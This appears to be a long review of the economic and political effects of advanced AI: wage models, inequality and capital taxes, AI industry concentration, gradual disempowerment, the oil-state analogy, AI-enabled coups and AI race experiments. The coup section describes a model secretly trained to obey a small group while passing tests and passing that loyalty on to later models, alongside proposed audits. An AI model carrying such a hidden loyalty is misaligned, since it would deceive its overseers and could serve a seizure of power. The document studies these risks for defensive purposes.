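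Labour stays scarce as long as capital per worker exceeds Φ/(1 − Φ), where Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. The simulations start with Φ at 61% and 4.6 units of capital per worker, which gives labour 66% of income. If capital stayed at that level, labour would stop being scarce once Φ reached 82%, even though only humans could do the other 18% of tasks. Displaced workers would compete with machines, and a worker would earn only as much as a unit of capital. With the paper's parameters, that is about 64% less than the starting wage.

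Saving works against this, because additional capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. In the version of the model where some tasks always remain too hard for machines, the outcome depends on the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With the paper's parameters, wages grow faster as this rate rises to 9%, then more slowly, and above 18% they collapse. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

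| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise by about 2% a year, nearly in step with output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

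In the baseline AGI scenario, the economy ends up growing by 18% a year while wages stagnate. Workers do worse if natural resources are scarce. If 10% of income goes to minerals or other fixed inputs, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. Automating research could raise all incomes, including wages. A society could also keep labour scarce by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests. Slowing automation in an AGI scenario also helps workers, but it reduces output by a growing fraction. Pacing would therefore affect how income is divided as well as how safe AI is.

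In this model, one representative household does all the work and owns all the capital, so it can live on its capital when wages collapse. Real workers might not own any capital.

### The case for extreme inequality

In December 2025, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel revisited Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth keeps concentrating unless wars, spendthrift heirs or taxes interrupt it. The claim requires σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, to be above 1. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, they argue that Piketty was wrong about the past, citing a review of 2,419 estimates that robustly finds, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. Piketty, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, has argued that an elasticity slightly above 1 is enough, though he considers globalisation and weaker unions more plausible reasons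 for capital's rising share.

Trammell and Patel expect AI and robotics to make Piketty's assumption true. Once most income comes from capital, incomes become about as unequal as ownership. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For publicly traded shares it is probably above 0.9, since the richest 1% of households own 54% of them and the poorest half own 1%.

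Fortunes would then diverge further, because the rich save more and have access to better investments. Private companies, which most people cannot invest in, hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. If one family's wealth grows by 10% a year and another's by 8%, the ratio between their fortunes increases sixfold in a century. In the past, capital accumulation pushed returns down and wages up, which limited the effect on incomes. Poor countries would also lose a route to growth, since they have caught up by bringing modern equipment to underused workers. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated across borders, could prevent extreme inequality.

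### Which premises economists dispute

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise, but thinks it could level off. The share would reach 100% only if machines could perfectly replace people in everything or capital grew without limit. For capital to grow without limit, each additional machine would always have to earn enough to cover its loss of value plus the return savers want for waiting, perhaps 3% to 5% a year.

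In the example with σ = 2, suppose capital earns 40% a year at the start. Once capital per worker has grown *k*-fold, the return is 16% + 24%/√*k*, which falls towards 16% as *k* rises but never below it.

| Yearly loss of value, plus 3% for savers | Capital per worker stops at | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 times its starting level | 48% |
| 17% | 36 times | 80% |
| 10% | No limit | Approaches 100% |

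Albrecht thinks a 30% loss is plausible for advanced AI hardware because new models quickly make old ones obsolete. But old chips lose value because new ones do more for the same money. This weakens the argument, since investors can also add capacity more cheaply. Limits on land or energy seem a better reason to expect accumulation to stop. If it stops, capital owners may still receive most of the income, but workers keep wages that governments can tax or subsidise.

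**People may not spend all their money on what machines make.** In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, described a "relational sector" where customers pay for a human's involvement. In one of his experiments, people bid much more for an art print made by a person than for one made by AI. The premium shrank when bidders learned that there were 500 copies.

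Trammell addresses the objection in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose people get satisfaction of 10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) from *K* units of machine-made goods and 1 − *e*^(−*L*) from *L* units of human services, with *L* fixed at 1. When *K* is 1, labour receives 9% of spending. At *K* = 5 it receives 52%, and at *K* = 10 it receives 99%, because people have almost all the machine-made goods they want. So labour's share could rise even if people like human services only mildly.

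Trammell doubts that demand for human services will keep labour's share of income high, because inventors keep finding new things to sell. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have wrongly predicted that people would tire of horses and yurts and spend everything on singers. Human services also take up customers' time, which becomes more valuable as the alternatives improve. And a few rich people who never tire of accumulating could keep capital's share high by themselves. Imas replies that economists lack the data on demand to settle the question. Even if labour's share stays high, most of it could go to a few star performers.

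**Human owners keep their property.** Zvi Mowshowitz considers this the weakest premise. In *Dos Capital*, he argues that AI systems able to do all work would also make the best investments, and would end up with most property if the law let them own it. Even if the law didn't allow this, there would be little reason to expect existing claims to survive such an upheaval. If this premise fails, a tax to divide wealth among human owners would address the wrong problem.

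**Inequality matters even when everyone is rich.** Mowshowitz would accept a world where some people own galaxies if everybody else lived long and well, and he thinks a very small tax could pay for that. But he agrees with one objection to such inequality, that great wealth turns into political power.

**A capital tax can reduce inequality without raising workers' incomes.** Albrecht argues that workers would bear much of the tax's cost. In the middle row of the last table, wages settle at 1.80 per worker. With a 20% tax on capital income after depreciation, they settle at 1.57, because savers still want a 3% return after tax and so hold less capital. The tax raises 0.19 per worker, so even if workers receive all of it, they have 1.76 and are slightly worse off. Inequality still falls, because the owners' income drops by 29%.

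Mowshowitz reports that the economist Tom Holden would tax consumption instead. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving, but they object that it would leave ownership concentrated. Imas sees a similar drawback in a basic income, since recipients would depend on whoever held power. Giving people shares avoids that dependence, but someone has to choose the right companies.

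### What the labour share shows so far

Pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Another official measure of workers' share, covering non-farm businesses, was 52.8% in the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level*, 2026). That series began in 1947 and was at 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026).

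These figures fit the prediction that capital's share will rise, but they can't show that AI is the cause. Much of the decline in labour's share came before capable AI models existed, and weaker unions, globalisation and a temporary rise in profits would all have the same effect. Imas adds that accounting rules have changed, and that by one economist's estimate labour's share has not fallen at all when the rules are held constant. He also said in June that studies of US employment had found hardly any effect of AI. We can't infer σ from these figures either, because a single number for one country does not separate a change in technology from a change in the amount of capital.

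### A few AI companies or many

Even if capital takes most of the income, ownership of the AI industry could be narrow or broad. Scale favours a few large companies, because training a model costs the same however many people use it. A $10 billion training bill is $1,000 per customer for a company with 10 million customers but $100 for one with 100 million, so the larger company can charge less and still pay for its next model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that spending goes to serving customers, so it overstates the fixed cost, but few newcomers could raise that much.

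Falling costs work the other way. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science, the cost of which fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

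Followers can also copy. Some train their models on the outputs of better ones, and others build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimated that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Many of the strongest come from China, whose developers Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as heavily open-weight.

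The cost estimate is weak evidence that the market will stay competitive. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that it does not measure the average price of using AI. The rate also varies by benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found costs falling 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. The leading companies are also cutting their own costs, which is why Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, considers open models less of a threat to those companies than they appear. A leader that cut its costs faster than its competitors could keep the difference as profit.

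A year's lead may also be worth more in future. If recursive self-improvement speeds up the leader's progress, a follower that stays one year behind will fall further behind in capability. For now, Epoch AI thinks a company whose models stopped improving would struggle to keep a market advantage, and that companies are therefore under pressure to keep building better ones. The competition that keeps AI cheap therefore also pushes companies to race. Merging developers would reduce that pressure but leave fewer owners. Trammell and Patel mention a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to merge frontier projects into a few companies that would be regulated like utilities and whose shares the public could buy.

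Competition among AI companies would not necessarily protect workers. If it eliminated developers' profits, the gains would go to their customers and to the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as chips or electricity. Korinek and Suh expect compute to earn very high returns at first and ordinary ones once there is enough of it. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth from railways went to people who traded the goods carried by rail, not to the railways' owners.

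### Why redistribution may need other countries

Countries that tax capital face another prisoner's dilemma, because each can lose capital to a country that does not tax it. Suppose two countries each tax 100 of capital income at 30% and collect 30. If one cuts its rate to 25% and draws 60 of that income from the other, it collects 40 and its neighbour collects 12. If both cut, no income moves and each collects 25.

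Automation would probably make the problem worse. Robot factories need no local workforce, so investors can build them almost anywhere. High returns also speed up the move, because owners can leave their old machines where they are and reinvest their profits elsewhere. In an example from Trammell and Patel, an investor with equal capital in two countries puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years; at a 100% return, it does after about seven months. Taxes on land and other natural resources avoid the problem, but these earn only about 5% of world income.

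Governments have already tried to limit tax competition. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15% for multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a subsidiary pays 9% in a tax haven, the parent company's government can collect the other 6%. If that government does not, other countries where the group operates can. The haven then gains little from its low rate and may as well charge 15% itself, so the agreement can work without every country's consent.

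The global minimum tax agreement has held only in part. EU members, Britain, Japan and others began to apply it in 2024, but the US Congress never adopted it, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that it had no force in the United States. That June, the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the rules that let foreign governments collect the shortfall when profits are taxed below the minimum elsewhere. The wider group of countries accepted this in January 2026. Countries can still charge the minimum on profits that American companies earn within their borders. Because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, the exemption makes the tax a discouraging precedent for sharing the gains from AI. The tax also sets only a low minimum rate on company profits, far from the progressive tax on capital that Trammell and Patel want.

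Enforcement could become harder still. In 2010 the United States pushed Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to banks that did not cooperate. It could do this because tax havens have small economies. Trammell and Patel warn that in an automated world, the country that attracts the most capital could soon outgrow all the others combined and would have little to fear from sanctions. They hope, without much confidence, that AI will make agreements easier to monitor and enforce. Albrecht adds that even a perfect global agreement would only stop capital from moving, and savers could still avoid the tax by saving less.

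A company could also promise in advance to share its gains. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI developers make a binding commitment to give away part of any profits that reach an extraordinary share of world output. Suppose the pledge is 20% of profits above 1% of world output, and world output is $120 trillion. A developer earning $2.2 trillion would owe $200 billion, while one earning $50 billion would owe nothing. Signing costs little while such profits seem unlikely, and the money could go to countries that have no AI industry to tax. Sharing the gains would also weaken the motive to race, as in the models of Gan and Tan.

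Collecting the payment would be difficult, because by then the company would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and its shareholders and its government might both prefer to keep the money. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, with the excess to go to its non-profit parent, but dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A clause of this kind also depends on one company making enormous profits. If competition spreads the gains among thousands of firms and their suppliers, no company reaches the threshold for payment, even if the world has become very unequal.

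## Arguments that AI would concentrate political power

Public shareholdings and taxes on capital would spread the gains from AI only if governments continued to want that. Governments have had practical reasons to look after their citizens, because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Several writers argue that AI would remove those reasons, or would let a small group take power directly.

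### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future without anyone, human or machine, plotting to take it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
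3. If AI does the work instead, people lose much of both kinds of influence.
4. Some activities already pay well and harm people. AI would make them more effective.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against limits on automation.
6. Eventually people can't command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

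For the state, the third step concerns taxes, force and law. A government funded by taxes on workers gains by educating them. If it relies on human soldiers and police, it has to keep their loyalty, avoid doing too much harm to their families, and accept that some will refuse orders. Human judges and officials also use discretion when they apply the law. These restraints weaken if AI companies pay most of the tax, machines do the policing, and AI systems draft laws too complex for people to understand. The results might look good for a long time. Crime could fall and elections could continue while voters and even ministers gradually lost influence over what the government did.

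Redistribution could deepen the problem, because people living on a basic income would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

These arguments depend largely on the claim that governments respond more to people's usefulness than to their votes. Pensioners are evidence against this claim, because they do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend large sums on them, partly because they vote and partly because younger voters expect to grow old. But these states still need younger people's work, and no country has tested whether votes alone would keep a government responsive to citizens whose work it didn't need.

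Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this story every feedback loop makes matters worse and nobody organises against the trend. Yet people act on what they expect, not only on what has already happened. Depositors who expect a bank to fail, for example, withdraw their money and cause the failure. If many people expect AI to make them powerless, they may force governments to change course well before it does. This makes a smooth, unopposed loss of power less likely, though it does not show that the resistance would win. Timing probably matters most, since a general strike is a strong threat only while the economy runs on human labour.

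AI could also make people better at defending their interests. Many agreements that would benefit everyone never happen because it takes too much effort to establish the facts, work out what each party wants, bargain over terms and check compliance. AI advocates that faithfully represented their users could make each of these steps easier, so that a million tenants could negotiate as effectively as one large landlord. Coalitions of people and AI systems could use some of their gains to build defences against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and manipulation, which would make the coalitions harder to attack and more attractive to join. Cooperation would then be a competitive advantage, so competition would not have to erode what people value.

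This hopeful path requires that defence be easier than attack and that nobody gain an unbeatable lead. Bargains also depend on what each party can offer, so someone who owns nothing and whose work nobody needs would get little even with a perfect negotiator. Easy bargaining therefore works best if people enter the period with votes, property or both.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest detecting disempowerment by measuring AI's share of national income separately from capital's, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. Those figures would show how much work people had handed over, and policy would show whether they had also lost influence. The argument would gain support if governments increasingly overrode large majorities as the human share of work fell, and lose support if highly automated countries kept voting governments out of office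 and spending on people who earned little.

### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025) make a narrower argument about revenue in *The Intelligence Curse*. They say powerful organisations invest in people because people bring in money or can threaten those organisations' hold on power. Once AI can replace labour, the money comes from machines, and investing in people no longer pays off.

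Suppose a government spends $100,000 on educating a child, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $150,000. If competition from AI cuts the rise in earnings to $200,000, it gets back only $60,000. That is less than it spent, so a government that cared only about revenue would stop paying for the education.

Drago and Laine compare this future to rentier states, which live on income from a natural resource instead of taxes on their people. Many such states suffer from the "resource curse", in which the resource leaves a country poorer or worse governed than it would be without it. But results vary widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s onwards. By 2010, child deaths in Oman had fallen to 9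 per 1,000 births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea were still at 109. One explanation is that rulers who fear revolt provide public services to win support. Drago and Laine think the AI version of the curse would be worse, because they expect AI to make revolt easier to prevent, and because oil runs out and oil states still need people to run them.

Political scientists have tested the oil version extensively. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015), a review of hundreds of studies, finds strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico made a lasting transition to democracy. The usual explanation is that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and spending high, which reduces demands for accountability. A field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia supports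 this explanation. A treatment involving taxation led people to monitor officials more closely, while one involving a windfall did not.

Losing oil revenue seems to have the opposite effect. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked. Ten years later, 33 of them were more democratic. Some of that reflects a general trend, but after 15 years their democracy scores had risen about 9 points out of 100 relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak and protests for democracy increased, as the theory predicts.

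Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 and found no resource curse. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that this finding held only until the 1970s. Since 1980, autocracies without much oil have become democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The likely reason is that foreign companies kept most of the oil profits until governments nationalised the industry and took the money themselves.

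This finding complicates the analogy with AI, because private companies earn the revenue from today's frontier models and governments only tax it. The AI industry therefore resembles oil before nationalisation, when the curse was weak or absent. If a government took over its AI companies, perhaps for national security, oil after nationalisation, when the curse was worse, would become the closer comparison. Private ownership has a different danger, which is that AI companies can try to influence elections at home, whereas foreign oil companies never had to win elections in the countries where they drilled.

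Oil also does more to preserve dictatorships than to destroy democracies. Ross reports that studies disagree about its effect on existing democracies, and some find that it stabilises them. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest and capable civil service before it found oil. It saved the proceeds in a fund that Drago and Laine put at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* links a recent decline in trust to voters' annoyance that the government was not spending more of the fund, but describes this as a mild form of the resource curse.

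Timor-Leste is a harder case for the theory because it had none of Norway's advantages. It was poor when it became independent in 2002, had little experience of self-government and soon saw serious violence. Between 2008 and 2022, withdrawals from its petroleum fund paid for an average of 85% of state spending. Yet rival parties have repeatedly handed over power peacefully after elections. *Avoiding the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson, 2023) attributes this to the main parties' belief in democracy, their popular legitimacy, the absence of a dominant party, and the conduct of foreign governments and organisations.

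Norway and Timor-Leste show that a democracy can survive when its government doesn't rely on taxing its citizens. But both governments still need citizens to staff the police, the army and the ministries, so they can't show what happens when a government needs no citizens at all. Some people doubt that such a state could stay under human control for long. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected on the forum LessWrong that AI able to automate the whole economy would already be dangerous enough to make loss of control the greater worry.

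Drago and Laine say the curse will have begun when state revenues look more like those of resource exporters. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75% in Saudi Arabia. But oil also supplies about 30% in Norway, so revenue figures alone would wrongly suggest that Norway has the curse. A better test would compare similar countries as their income from AI rises. The analogy would be a good one if the countries that earn most from AI cut schooling and health care and held less competitive elections, but not if most of them behaved like Norway.

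### Seizing power with AI

Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the government, and workers to keep the economy going. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that AI could replace these people and so remove the need to persuade them. They describe three ways this could help a small group seize power.

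The most open way to concentrate political power with AI is for a head of state to build an AI workforce loyal to them. Suppose an illegal order has to pass through ten officers, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is about 35%. If AI systems that always obey replace eight of the officers, that chance rises to 81%.

A few people at a developer might also secretly train a model to be loyal to them while behaving normally in tests. If the armed forces adopted that model, it could act against the government that bought it. If it helped to build later models, it could pass its loyalty on to them. The compromised systems would not need to be in the majority, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

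A group with exclusive access to the best AI systems could use them to plan strategy, design weapons, persuade the public and break into computer networks before anyone else had comparable help. Recursive self-improvement would make this more dangerous by widening the group's lead.

Obedient AI can protect a constitution as well as threaten it. A conspirator can bribe or frighten a human officer, but if developers train a model to refuse unlawful orders, every copy should refuse. Ten such systems in the chain of command would stop the order in the example every time. The danger therefore depends on who writes the systems' instructions and whether anyone else can inspect them. Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards including AI that obeys the law, audits for hidden loyalties and wider access to powerful systems.

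Rivals can also check one another. A faction with a strong model is less of a threat if the legislature, the courts, the opposition and several companies have models of similar strength. But having several developers is not enough if the armed forces buy from only one of them. Coups have been rare in rich, long-established democracies, which is somewhat reassuring, but most of that record comes from a time when armies consisted entirely of people.

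Blind tests would provide unusually direct evidence about hidden loyalties. One team plants a loyalty in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. If the auditors regularly found it, that would count strongly against this part of the argument, while regular failure would support it. For the other two routes, the worrying signs would be military systems under one office's sole control and a growing gap between the models developers use internally and those everyone else can use.

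### Rivalry, secrecy and central control

The argument from security holds that a state racing to build advanced AI to protect its freedoms weakens them, even if its government means no harm to its citizens and nobody attempts the coup that Katzke and Futerman fear. The government believes that advanced AI will bring military advantage and that a hostile state may get it first. It limits who may know about the work to stop spies from stealing it, and it gathers chips, money and researchers into a few projects under executive control to move faster. Legislators, judges and journalists can't scrutinise decisions they don't know about, and officials can treat criticism as help to the enemy. These arrangements last as long as the rivalry does.

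Jedlička notes that the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, helped to create the military-industrial complex, the alliance of armed forces and arms makers that President Eisenhower warned about in 1961. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and co-authors, who argued in 2024 that among competing states "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

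In the past, what made states effective was often good for their people. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Rivalry between states therefore sometimes made them freer. The security argument is strongest if AI reverses this by making a large, educated and loyal population less important in war.

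The best evidence on the other side is the Cold War, when the United States kept enormous secrets for four decades and remained a democracy. Rivalry also helped the civil rights movement, since the government told the Supreme Court in *Brown v. Board of Education* that racial discrimination was damaging the country's standing abroad. Secrecy slows research by cutting scientists off from one another, so open societies may have a competitive reason to stay open. A country could also lose its freedom if an autocracy defeated it. Anyone weighing the danger of losing should also consider the domestic effects of trying to win, though the argument from security does not show that racing is a mistake.

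Evidence for this argument would include a single classified national project, a shrinking number of legislators with access, and pressure on companies that try to limit what the state does with their models, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. An especially informative test would come if a rival fell far behind or accepted an agreement. If controls then loosened, rivalry was probably the cause. If they stayed, officials wanted them for other reasons, and an agreement with the rival would not have protected domestic freedom.

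### What a country could do alone

A country could take most of the measures needed to prevent AI-enabled coups by itself. Audits, military systems built to follow the law, and several independent suppliers cost little compared with the models and need not slow development much. A government also has reason to stop generals or companies from overthrowing it. It has less reason to restrain itself, so legislatures and courts would have to insist on rules while they still had the power to do so. Help from abroad matters mainly for countries that buy foreign models and can't inspect how developers trained them.

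Experience with oil suggests that domestic institutions can also do a lot to prevent an intelligence curse. Norway saved its oil money without a treaty, and a democracy could set up a similar fund for AI revenue before that revenue became large. Countries would need to coordinate because they compete with one another on taxes.

Whether countries need to coordinate to prevent gradual disempowerment depends on how far keeping people in charge would set them back against their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think that limits on AI's influence need international coordination, because otherwise the countries that give people the least say could become the most powerful. Suppose an automated economy could grow by 18% a year, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenario, and rules that reserve decisions for people cut that to 9%. After ten years, a country with the rules would have an economy less than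 half the size of a rival's that started out equal. Some rules would do less harm. Human judges may be slow, but a country is unlikely to lose a war or an export market because of them. States could keep people in charge of courts, elections and public administration without international agreements, which they would need mostly for military command and the parts of the economy exposed to foreign competition.

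The pressure towards secrecy and central control comes from outside, so no country can remove it alone. A legislature can still limit the damage, for example by giving more of its members access to classified programmes and putting expiry dates on emergency powers. Reducing the pressure requires each side to have some assurance about what the other is building. Mutual inspection could provide that assurance and would also expose secret projects to outside scrutiny, though the inspecting body could itself become too powerful.

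## Experiments and simulation games about AI races

The models and arguments so far predict competitors' behavior from their incentives. Researchers have also watched people and AI models compete in simplified races for small prizes or in role-played crises.

### People in a two-player race

The most direct test with people is an online experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each participant ran a company racing an anonymous rival for "technological supremacy". In every round, both companies chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps, and then saw each other's choices and progress. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine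 rounds on average.

The company with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. The companies also earned points every round. Each got 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the company that chose Unsafe got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

Choosing Unsafe development created a risk that the winner (or both companies in a tie) would suffer a setback at the end and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the company's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

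The table shows what a company could expect to earn in a nine-round race.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival that is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Safe, against a rival that is always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the two higher risk levels, the companies do much better if both stay Safe. But one Unsafe choice is enough to break a tie and win the prize, and a company that stays Safe while the other keeps racing gets almost nothing. At the 10% risk level, two companies that always race earn slightly more than two that never do, so there is no real dilemma.

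Fernández Domingos and Han pre-registered their main predictions, recording them before they collected any data. They expected participants to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. Both predictions failed. After the first round, participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and their appetite for risk made no detectable difference. In the 90% group, a winner who chose Unsafe that often had about an even chance of losing everything.

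The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that participants did not behave as the original model predicted. People in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that account for participants' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups were not closely matched either, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people take fewer risks when the risks are greater.

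The paper's main findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for other patterns after their predictions failed. Some patterns found this way arise by chance, so the findings need to be tested on new data. The regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

The clearest pattern was that participants tended to copy their rivals. Among participants whose own last choice was Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (the regression coefficient was 0.607, and *e*^0.607 ≈ 1.8). The 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio runs from about 1.3 to 2.7. For example, if a participant had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival, an odds ratio of 1.8 would mean a chance of about 65% after an Unsafe move.

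This doesn't prove that one player's move caused the other's, because both players' choices also depend on what happened earlier in the race. Some pairs may also have been bolder than others from the start. In the regression that the researchers planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient is only 0.282 (a factor of 1.3) and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

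The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has less support. When both companies had just chosen Safe, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe rose by about a third for each step behind. That result was barely significant, and not significant when the regression left out first-round choices. When either company had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show almost no effect of position or slightly more risk-taking by the leader.

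If participants really were copying their rivals, one reckless developer could lead careful ones to take more risks, and visible restraint could spread the same way, roughly as in an assurance game. But participants saw every choice their rival made, whereas real developers often have to guess what their rivals are doing. The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

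The risk was also private, since a setback wiped out the winner's earnings and cost the loser nothing. In most of the formal models, a catastrophe harms everyone. If the risk were shared, people might be more careful because their choices would endanger others, but they might also give up on caution because it could not protect them from a careless rival.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put AI models through the same race. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played against copies of themselves, and the researchers compared them with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was:

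| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its choices had no strong predictor, whereas the rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. It chose Unsafe 33% of the time overall, which implies that it nearly always chose Safe at 60% as well. At each risk level, it therefore nearly always made the choice that would earn both companies more if both made it, according to the table of earnings above. People responded much less to the risk than Claude Opus 5 did.

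People also varied more than any model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. Human players appeared in all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's races all fell into two. Copies of one model are therefore a poor substitute for a group of people, even if their average behaviour is similar.

Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also raced in groups of three, four and five. The formal models mostly predict more risk as competitors are added, but neither GPT model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the groups grew. GPT-5-nano chose it 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so this is not a clean test of the prediction.

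Instructions affected the models' choices far more than the number of players did. The researchers gave some models a sentence describing their company's executive as having one of six levels of appetite for risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no correlation with behaviour (−0.015).

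A model can also make a plausible move without understanding the race. Pham and colleagues tested the understanding of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of questions about how a round would change the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. The stronger models may well understand the game better, but until someone tests them in the same way, their choices are evidence only of how they act under these instructions, not of how they weigh safety against speed.

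### Models in prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

*GT-HarmBench* covers a wider range of situations in less depth, because each is a single decision with no later rounds. It starts with 1,612 entries from a catalogue of AI risks and keeps the 604 that involve several parties whose choices affect one another. GPT-5.1 wrote a story for each kind of game that fitted a risk, and 1,535 stories passed the quality checks. In one prisoner's dilemma, two defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

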